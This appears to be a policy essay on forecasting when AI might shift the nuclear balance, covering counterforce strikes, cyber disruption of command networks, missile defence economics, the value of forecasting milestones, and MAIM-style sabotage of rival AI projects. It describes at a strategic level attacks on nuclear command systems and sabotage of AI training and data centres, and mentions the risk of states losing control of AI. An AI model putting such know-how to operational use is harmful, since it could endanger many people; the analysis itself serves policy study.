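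Destroying every truck would still leave the submarines. RAND's Edward Geist thinks combining sensor reports may be too hard for any computer here too, though Winter-Levy isn't sure he would go that far. Fearon objects that the attack would involve thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could rehearse against the real target, so he doesn't see how even AGI could reliably estimate its chance of success.

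### Cutting off the order to retaliate

Disabling command networks appears to need the least further progress in AI, because AI can already break into hardened simulated networks without help. The American nuclear command system includes more than 150 separate systems, from satellites that detect missile launches to airborne command posts. Winter-Levy considers cyberattacks the most plausible way for AI to threaten such a system. However, cyberattacks can do little to a command bunker 700 metres underground.

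The disruption from a cyberattack would also have to last until the attacker destroyed the weapons or overthrew the government, and Fearon expects damage to communications to be temporary. Even Pimpale, who thinks AI could defeat retaliation, considers it unlikely that anyone could outright hack a launch-on-warning system, which lets a country fire when sensors detect an attack, before any warhead has landed. He expects AI to confuse or delay the victim instead.

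Delaying the victim's launch order could help an attacker destroy its silos. Land-based missiles take roughly 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China, and Pimpale notes that missiles fired on a low path from a nearby submarine could cover 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes. If the victim couldn't give an order in that time, it might lose every silo. But an hour without orders would not disarm a submarine on patrol.

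Some states have also prepared for losing contact altogether. British submarine commanders carry a sealed letter from the prime minister to open if they conclude that an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union designed a system called Perimeter to pass on launch authority if the leadership stopped responding. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, notes that accounts differ on how it worked and whether it was ever fully in service. An attacker would have to defeat these arrangements too, so autonomous cyber operations could contribute to a first strike but would probably not be enough for one.

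### Stopping the missiles that survive

A missile defence system has to track warheads moving at about 20 times the speed of sound, tell them apart from decoys and hit them within half an hour. AI could help with tracking and perhaps with designing lighter interceptors. The larger problem is cost. Winter-Levy reports that the United States is discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

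Pimpale mainly argues that AI could make intercepting a missile cheaper than building one. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the defender loses any spending race. If AI cuts the price of the interceptor to $100,000 while the rival still pays $1 million per missile, the defender wins. He expects AI to cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s, even without progress in robotics.

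Pimpale's evidence comes from the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development takes 28 to 48% of their spending, and administration and sales take 21 or 22%. The remaining 31 to 51% is the cost of providing what they sell. If AI did all the research and office work at no cost, total costs would fall by a factor of two to three. For a tenfold cut, production would also have to become three to five times cheaper. Pimpale argues that AI research would bring some of that saving, because components are expensive mainly for the design and testing that go into them. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is facing, can cost over $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts. Still, a tenfold cut without better robots looks optimistic.

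Comparing the price of one missile with that of one interceptor also understates the cost of defence. According to *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, the United States would need more than 1,600 interceptors in space to reliably destroy a single North Korean Hwasong-18, because it would have to spread them around the planet. Each additional missile launched from the same area at the same time would require about 1,600 more. At $100,000 apiece, 1,600 interceptors cost $160 million, which is 160 times Pimpale's price for a missile. He imagines tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, but 40,000 could stop only about 25 of these missiles launched together.

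Missile defence is easier if a first strike has already destroyed most of the rival's missiles. Suppose the rival has 300 and the strike destroys 95% of them. If the defence has a 90% chance of stopping each of the remaining 15, the chance of stopping them all is about 21%, and an average of 1.5 get through. With a 99% chance against each missile, the chance of stopping them all is about 86%. A combined attack is therefore more plausible than either a perfect strike or a perfect shield, though it requires progress on both. This calculation covers only bombs delivered by missile. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel thousands of miles, and Fearon points out that a state could smuggle small bombs into the attacker's cities in advance.

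### How much damage a leader would accept

Whether one or two missiles are too many is a political question, and specialists disagree about the answer. Winter-Levy describes two schools. The first, dominant among academics, holds that destroying 90% of a major rival's weapons achieves nothing useful, because the other 10% would still devastate the attacker. For China, which has about 600 warheads, 10% would be 60. The second, which has long guided American policy, sees a huge difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. Its supporters think that being able to limit the damage makes American threats more credible, even if no president ever orders a first strike.

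Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, is closer to the second school. He requires the attacker to destroy "almost all" of the enemy's silos, launchers and submarines and to avoid "unacceptable damage" in return. By that standard, AI could defeat retaliation years before it could find every submarine, and some leaders might never need it to find them all.

American leaders also declined to disarm the Soviet Union during the several years when only the United States had nuclear weapons. Pimpale replies that accurate missiles could now carry much smaller warheads, which might cut the death toll of a first strike from tens of millions to tens of thousands. This might weaken the moral objection to a first strike, but a president would still have to risk American cities on an untested system.

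A third leading nuclear power makes a first strike riskier. CNAS's *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025) describes a shift from two leading nuclear powers to three as China has built up its forces. If the United States used much of its arsenal against one rival, it would have fewer weapons left to deter the other.

### Whether the defender has time to respond

Most of the countermeasures work only if the defender adopts them in time. Pruet and colleagues illustrate the danger with the Columbia class, the twelve submarines that the United States is building to carry its nuclear missiles. If AI made undersea sensing advance ten times as fast by 2030, the field would make a century's worth of progress by 2040 and reach the level otherwise expected in 2130. The last Columbia would not yet have made its first deployment, but undersea sensing would already be fifty years beyond the level once expected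 at the end of its service life.

In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) explain why nuclear forces change so slowly. Construction of the first Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and is due to finish in 2031, and even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. The three, who work at or with the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, aren't sure that any modification would protect existing systems from weaknesses AI might find. They would rather prepare many different ways to retaliate, including some the United States has developed but never deployed. They admit that this could set off an arms race.

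The tenfold speed-up is an assumption, and a century of progress in sensing might also include better ways to hide. A navy can change a submarine's patrol area or decoys much faster than it can replace the hull. But the example shows why a long-lived weapon is at a disadvantage against an opponent whose science has sped up, and why automated research matters to nuclear retaliation even though it doesn't destroy submarines directly.

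How much warning the defender gets depends on the attacker's method. The defender would notice a million sensors in the ocean or thousands of interceptors in orbit, and could start to respond while the attacker was still building them. Winter-Levy warns that the defender might not notice a sudden improvement in how the United States analyses data it already has. Better analysis is less likely than new sensors to find everything, but the defender may not know that it needs to hide its forces better.

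*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* concludes that nuclear weapons mainly give a country time, which is most valuable if the country can use it to improve its own AI. It argues that an American lead probably would not let the United States disarm China, because China has its own AI industry and could keep strengthening its forces. Russia has far more warheads but almost no ability to compete in AI, so it might keep its deterrent for years and still fall too far behind to catch up. Smaller nuclear powers would be easier to disarm. A milestone that shifts the balance between the United States and Pakistan may therefore not change the balance between the United States and China.

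### The fear of losing the deterrent

A government may act long before anyone can disarm it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that as disarming strikes become more feasible, every nuclear power has to assume a higher risk of losing its weapons. Pimpale expects worried states to build more warheads, rely more on launch on warning, threaten each other's satellites, and target the chip and AI industries that create the danger. One of his readers commented that these reactions could begin well before the mid-2030s, since governments need only believe that the technology is coming.

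Some of these steps would protect the deterrent but also make accidental war more likely. A state that fears for its command network might let lower-ranking officers order a launch. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that states with little confidence in their second strike are also more likely to use AI in dangerous ways, for example to speed up early warning. In 1983 the Soviet warning system falsely reported an American attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction. A state that wanted a faster response might remove this human check or train officers to trust the warning system.

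The article also gives reasons for doubt. Armed forces want systems that work, and leaders want to keep control over escalation. In the foreword to the IST survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, retired general Jack Shanahan and IST's chief executive, Philip Reiner, write that policy has kept nuclear launch decisions away from AI, but that AI is spreading through the sensing, warning and decision-support parts of nuclear command, which shape what decision-makers believe.

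A frightened state might also attack its rival's AI programme. Rendall and colleagues doubt that leaders would risk nuclear war over something they may regard as science fiction, though they think this could change if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. Pruet and colleagues likewise think states would have little reason to attack if AI's benefits arrive gradually, and much more if they arrive abruptly.

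None of this has to change which side would win a war. If one state's new sensors lead its rival to build 500 more warheads, the balance may end up where it started, at greater expense and with more chances for an accident. But a forecaster who assumes the danger begins when the capability first works will probably date it too late.

### How the milestones change order

The best milestone depends on whether the forecast covers only the defeat of nuclear retaliation, which a strategic monopoly requires, or also smaller shifts such as subnuclear dominance.

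| Milestone | If only the defeat of retaliation counts | If lesser shifts also count |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous cyber operations | Could delay a response while other weapons do the rest | One of the earliest candidates |
| Strategic planning | Could coordinate a strike but not find the targets | Early gains, in small steps |
| AGI | Might expose mobile launchers through better analysis | A good guide to overall military strength |
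| Automated AI research | Affects whether the rival has time to respond | Affects how long an advantage lasts |
| Superintelligence | The likeliest source of new ways to find submarines | Useful for new weapons, but perhaps late |
| Automated production | Probably necessary for enough sensors and interceptors | Most useful for a long war |

If a forecaster counts only the defeat of retaliation, superintelligence and automated production rank highest, and the date probably depends on whichever comes later. Pimpale's mid-2030s estimate is close to Greenblatt's late-2034 median for production parity, although Pimpale thinks robots are unnecessary. The date moves earlier if the forecaster also believes that leaders would accept losing a few cities. If she agrees with Fearon, no milestone in the table makes the defeat of retaliation likely between great powers, so her choice of milestone will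 hardly change her forecast.

A forecaster who counts lesser shifts should put cyber operations, planning and AGI first, because nuclear weapons don't deter every attack. Fearon accepts that better conventional targeting could help a state seize territory that its nuclear-armed opponent doesn't consider vital. He gives the example of China disabling American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. A state with a large enough lead might also make a series of small demands, none of them worth a nuclear war. The rival could then lose a great deal even if all its submarines stayed hidden.

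## Whether a milestone can be recognised in time to be useful

Even the milestone most closely linked to a military shift doesn't help a forecaster much if nobody can tell when it has arrived. Some analysts expect clear signs, while others doubt there will be any or think there will be no definite moment to notice.

A useful conditioning milestone has to pass four tests:

1. People who disagree about AI can still agree on whether AI has reached the milestone.
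2. Outsiders can see that AI has reached it, including analysts in rival states.
3. It comes early enough for a government to prepare for the military effect.
4. Knowing whether it has arrived changes the probability of that effect by a good deal.

These tests conflict. The surrender of an enemy fleet is easy to verify and perfectly correlated with the outcome, but it comes too late to help with planning. A large order for AI chips comes early and is fairly easy to spot, but it barely changes the odds of winning a war.

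How early a milestone must come to be useful depends on how long recognition and preparation take. Suppose a milestone comes three years before its military effect, and a rival needs eighteen months to protect its networks and disperse its forces. The rival will be ready in time only if analysts agree within eighteen months that the milestone has passed. Delays of a year or two are normal for gradual changes. For example, the committee of economists that dates American recessions announced only in December 2008 that one had begun in December 2007.

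### How much a forecaster learns from a milestone

Forecasters can quantify the fourth test, value of information. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues did this in *Conditional Trees* (2024), a study for the Forecasting Research Institute. They asked 21 AI experts and three exceptionally skilled forecasters which events would most change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight skilled forecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how they would revise their views if it did or didn't happen.

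The value of information is how much a forecaster expects to revise her forecast when she learns the answer. So an event that would completely change her mind, but has almost no chance of happening, is of low value.

The Brier score, the mean squared error of a set of forecasts, gives a simple way to calculate this. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a military shift at 30%. Her squared error will be 0.7², or 0.49, if the shift happens and 0.3², or 0.09, if it doesn't. If 30% is the right probability, her expected score is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21.

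She can expect a better score if she first learns whether a milestone has arrived. The table compares two invented milestones.

| What she learns | Chance the milestone arrives | Chance of a shift if it arrives | Chance of a shift if it doesn't | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | – | – | 0.21 |
| Whether a moderate milestone has arrived | 50% | 50% | 10% | 0.17 |
| Whether a decisive milestone has arrived | 10% | 90% | About 23% | 0.17 |

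The arrival of the decisive milestone would make a shift almost certain, but nine times out of ten it doesn't arrive, and the forecaster only lowers her estimate from 30% to 23%. The moderate milestone moves her estimate by 20 percentage points whether or not it arrives, so the two outcomes are equally informative to her.

A demanding milestone can still be the better choice. The forecaster in the earlier example puts the chance of a shift by 2035 at 41%. She would raise this to 80% if superintelligence arrived, but only to 45% if the automated coder did. Learning whether superintelligence arrives cuts her expected score from 0.24 to 0.16. Learning the same about the automated coder cuts it only to 0.23, because she was already nearly sure it would come. However, the calculation doesn't account for how early she gets the news, and she might have to wait until 2035 to find out that superintelligence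 hasn't arrived.

McCaslin and colleagues also tested popular AI questions from two forecasting websites. Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. A popular question about machines reaching parity with human intelligence, which is close to AGI, achieved 0.14% of the maximum possible value. The best question from the interviews, about AI causing deaths on a large scale followed by an ineffectual response, achieved 6.34%.

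These scores don't apply to the military balance, because the forecasters were thinking about extinction. There were also only eight of them, mostly sceptical about that risk, and the more worried experts tended to prefer questions about AI's capabilities. But the result suggests that even a well-known milestone can be uninformative.

The study also has good examples of checkable definitions. One question is whether AI will take power away from citizens by 2030. The answer is yes if, for instance, AI systems in some country prevent at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

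A milestone's value to forecasters falls quickly when they can't reliably tell whether it has arrived. Suppose the forecaster in the table can't observe the moderate milestone and relies on an analyst who is right 80% of the time. She can raise her estimate only to 42% if he reports that it has arrived, and lower it only to 18% if he reports that it hasn't. Her expected score is then about 0.196, so she gets only about a third of the benefit of knowing for certain.

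### Whether anyone would notice

American national security practitioners disagree about whether reliable warning signs would come before an AGI-like system. In the IST survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, 39% were confident that they would, 39% were sceptical, and only 5% were very confident. A warning might also achieve little because, as respondents pointed out, the government has no process for deciding what to do when there is a sign that people are losing control of AI.

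A vocal minority of respondents objected to the terms AGI and superintelligence. One didn't consider them useful for policy. Others suspected that companies define AGI to suit themselves and will keep changing the definition to attract investors. These were optional written comments, so they don't show how common the view is. But if the suspicion about companies is right, AGI fails the first test, because the organisations best placed to announce it have a financial interest in whether it counts as reached.

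A different problem, which CNAS raises in its study of the United States and China, is that the emergence of AGI may be neither discrete nor observable. A change can be discrete but hard for outsiders to observe, like a secret weapons test, or observable but gradual, like a child growing tall. The emergence of AGI could be both gradual and hard to observe if a company slowly improved a model that only its own staff could use.

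The start of automated AI research would be even harder to see. Cotra's first threshold, adequacy, is the point at which AI could make some progress on its own if every human researcher disappeared. She explains in Planned Obsolescence that this point would be easy to miss because companies have no reason to let AI work without people when it can only just manage. Tens of thousands of AI agents writing terrible code might advance the field a little over several years, but a company with good engineers would never run the experiment. Cotra's best guess when she wrote was that the agents would get stuck within weeks, though she wasn't sure.

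Parity is also hard to check, because a company would have to compare losing all its researchers with losing all its AI. The last threshold, supremacy, should be easier to see. If people were slowing the work down, companies would save money by removing them, and outsiders would probably notice they were gone. But that warning would come years after research began to speed up.

The companies themselves should know much sooner. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) consider how much AI speeds up AI research the most relevant early sign of rapid gains. (Language models drafted most of this RAND report, while people directed and checked the work.) Sarma and colleagues want companies to measure this speedup in a standard way, because outsiders' estimates from indirect signs would be far less reliable. They also note that a company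 that publishes such figures alone may help its competitors or attract regulators, so each has a reason to wait for the others.

Governments are poorly placed to check what companies report. Many respondents in the IST survey said the US government lacks the expertise to test advanced AI independently and depends on the firms that sell it. A rival government usually has even less access, unless it has spies inside the company.

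### When a government renames the milestone

In the United States, the word "superintelligence" has become less useful as a marker since President Trump ordered federal agencies to use it in place of "AI" (White House, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, 29 September 2026). According to Giella, the order applies the new term to everything that American law already calls artificial intelligence. That includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people have set, such as a program that recommends films.

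*Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until late November, to draft a legal definition. *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) notes that some experts consider the new term more aspirational than accurate.

In December, Giella found agencies using both "AI" and the new term, "Super Intelligence", sometimes on the same page. The State Department describes Pax Silica, a programme to strengthen the AI supply chain, as its flagship effort on "Super Intelligence", but "AI" appears four times later on the page. The Department of Energy announced awards for "Super Intelligence" in science, and six of the twelve projects it listed have "AI" in their names. California's governor has told state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence".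 Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, expects Congress to reserve the new term for models at least close to real superintelligence.

Because of the order, a forecaster who asked in 2025 whether the US government would announce a superintelligence programme by 2030 would now have to answer yes, although the announcement is no evidence of what the technology can do. A Chinese analyst counting mentions of superintelligence in American documents would have seen a sharp rise in October for the same reason. She also couldn't safely assume that every mention was only a change of label, because the order claims that today's most advanced systems increasingly represent a new era of "Super Intelligence". Federal officials have a reason to use the term whatever system they are describing, since Trump has called anyone who still says "artificial intelligence" the enemy.

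A forecast can survive this if its author writes out what the AI must do and leaves the name out of the test.

### Deterrence by sabotage

A government that planned to stop a rival's AI project would need to recognise when the project was making dangerous progress. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues argue that great powers can deter each other from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage any project that comes too close. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

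The argument is that a state would fear two outcomes if its rival were about to build a vastly more powerful AI. The rival might lose control of the AI, or keep control and use it to dominate everyone else. Either outcome could threaten the state's survival, so it would rather wreck the project than wait. It could begin by spying, then have hackers or insiders secretly sabotage the AI's training. If that failed, it could openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, fire missiles at the data centre.

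Hendrycks and colleagues think these attacks would be hard to prevent. Building a large data centre underground might take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and hackers and disloyal staff could still attack it. A state that expects such attacks to make its project fail has less reason to start. Hendrycks and colleagues believe this deterrent already exists, although states would have to work to keep it stable.

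The threat takes effect when any rival believes that a project poses an unacceptable risk, which spares states from having to negotiate a shared definition of superintelligence. The main criticism of this trigger is that it is hard to see. A dangerous AI project may use the same kind of chips and buildings as a company that trains a shopping assistant, whereas a nuclear attack is unmistakable once the warheads land.

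False alarms could be common even with good intelligence. Suppose that one large AI project in ten is dangerous, and that a spy agency flags 90% of the dangerous projects but also 20% of the harmless ones. Out of 100 projects, it would flag 9 dangerous ones and 18 harmless ones. If it sabotaged them all, two-thirds of its targets would be harmless, and each attack could start a conflict between nuclear powers.

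AI could advance a long way while an agency waits for better evidence. Hendrycks and colleagues describe AI research speeding up tenfold once AI does all of it, which would fit a decade of progress into a year. If an agency took three months to confirm the speedup, AI would meanwhile have made two and a half years' worth of progress at the earlier pace.

Hendrycks and colleagues accept much of this. They call defining thresholds and watching rival projects "wicked problems", which have no clean technical solution. But they think spying is fairly easy, since a single unknown flaw in iPhones or in the messaging program Slack would be enough to watch most AI companies. They also want states to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. An AI inspector might one day examine a rival's code and report only whether the site was developing a destabilising model, without revealing secrets.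 Inspections would reduce false alarms, but the two states would first have to define a threshold by agreeing on what counts as destabilising.

Rendall and colleagues question whether cyberattacks would be enough to stop a rival's AI project, and they doubt that leaders would risk nuclear war over one. They allow for a possible exception, which they compare to the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States risked nuclear war to keep Soviet missiles out of Cuba. That crisis began with aerial photographs of the missile sites, and an AI project might never produce evidence as clear.

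Rivals who see a milestone coming may sabotage the project to prevent it, while a leader who keeps it secret may be able to surprise them. This complicates conditional forecasts, because the same AI could be more likely to shift the military balance when it is secret, and outside forecasters are least likely to know about it then.

### Whether AI has a threshold at all

The most radical objection to choosing a milestone is that AI has no single threshold to recognise. The Federation of American Scientists takes roughly this view of AI's risks. Some of the practitioners surveyed by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues similarly want the government to treat AI as an environment that changes deterrence, escalation and the time available for decisions, rather than as a tool to acquire.

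Electricity is a good comparison because it changed factories, communications and ships over several decades, and each change affected what armed forces could do. It would be odd to ask in which year electricity shifted the military balance. On this view, a forecaster who waits for AGI makes a similar mistake, and would do better to track how far AI has spread through each country's forces.

The technology may well improve gradually, but its effect on the military balance can still be sudden. Steady improvements in drones, for example, might make no difference to who would win a war over an island until one side had enough of them to overwhelm the other's defences.

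A forecaster also needs a marker even when the change has no natural dividing line. The claim that AI will gradually transform the balance of power fits almost any future, so nobody could show that it was wrong. Doctors have the same problem with high blood pressure, which does gradually more harm as it rises, but they still choose a number at which to begin treatment. Another number might work just as well, but without one they couldn't treat patients consistently.

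Sarma and colleagues recommend markers of this kind, which they call triggers for reassessment. They compare AI forecasts to the scenarios that defence planners use. Planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, and they can do the same for AI if they decide in advance which observations should make them change their plans. Examples of such observations are AI completing software projects of several weeks without help and AI automating more than half of AI research.

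Both triggers are more concrete than "AGI", but they still need refining. The first should specify the kind of project, because AI does best on work it can easily check. The second depends on companies' own figures, such as Anthropic's 26% for August 2026, and another company might count differently.

### Several markers instead of one

A single measure can also stop working. Sarma and colleagues report that leading AI benchmarks often become too easy within two years, and that test questions leak into training data. They prefer several imperfect signals to one definitive measure. They want analysts to update these signals continuously, because an annual review would be too slow if AI advanced very quickly in the late 2020s.

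The arithmetic partly supports them. An analyst who is right 80% of the time gives the forecaster with the moderate milestone about 36% of the benefit of certainty. If she follows the majority of three such analysts whose errors are independent, she will be right about 90% of the time and get about 63% of the benefit. But if all three rely on the same company's figures, they will tend to be wrong together, and the second and third may add almost nothing.

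Forecasters should therefore look for markers that depend on different kinds of evidence. The table shows roughly who would learn of each milestone first and what everyone else could check.

| Milestone | Who would probably know first | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| Automated AI research | The AI company | Published figures on AI's share of the work, and the pace of new models |
| AGI | The AI company, though others may dispute it | Results on a fixed list of real jobs |
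| Superintelligence | The AI company or a government project | Proofs and inventions that experts can verify |
| Autonomous cyber operations | An intelligence agency or an AI company | Independent tests on simulated networks |
| Strategic planning | The armed forces that use it | War games, if the results become public |
| Automated production | Many people at about the same time | Satellite images, electricity use and factory output |

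Automated production is the easiest milestone to observe, since nobody can hide thousands of new factories for long, but it may come too late for a rival to catch up. Automated research comes earlier and is much easier to hide. A forecaster who follows both can treat signs of automated research as a reason to prepare and automated production as confirmation.

CNAS recommends that Washington track the inputs to AGI, which would include chips, and important performance thresholds. The US government has begun to organise this kind of work through the Pentagon's AI Futures Steering Committee, which Congress created in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026. Congress charged it with analysing where advanced AI is heading, including technologies that could lead to AGI, and with assessing how far America's adversaries have got. This task is broad, so the committee must still decide which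 signs would change its mind.

A forecaster could make the milestone recognisable in time by including a test for it in the forecast. For example, the forecast might put the chance of a military shift by 2033 at 50% if at least two of three things happen by the end of 2029, and at 10% otherwise: independent testers watch an AI defeat a network with human defenders, auditors confirm that AI leads more than half of the research at a major company, and a country triples its output of military drones without hiring more workers. People could disagree about whether these are the right three, but in January 2030 they would know which probability applied.
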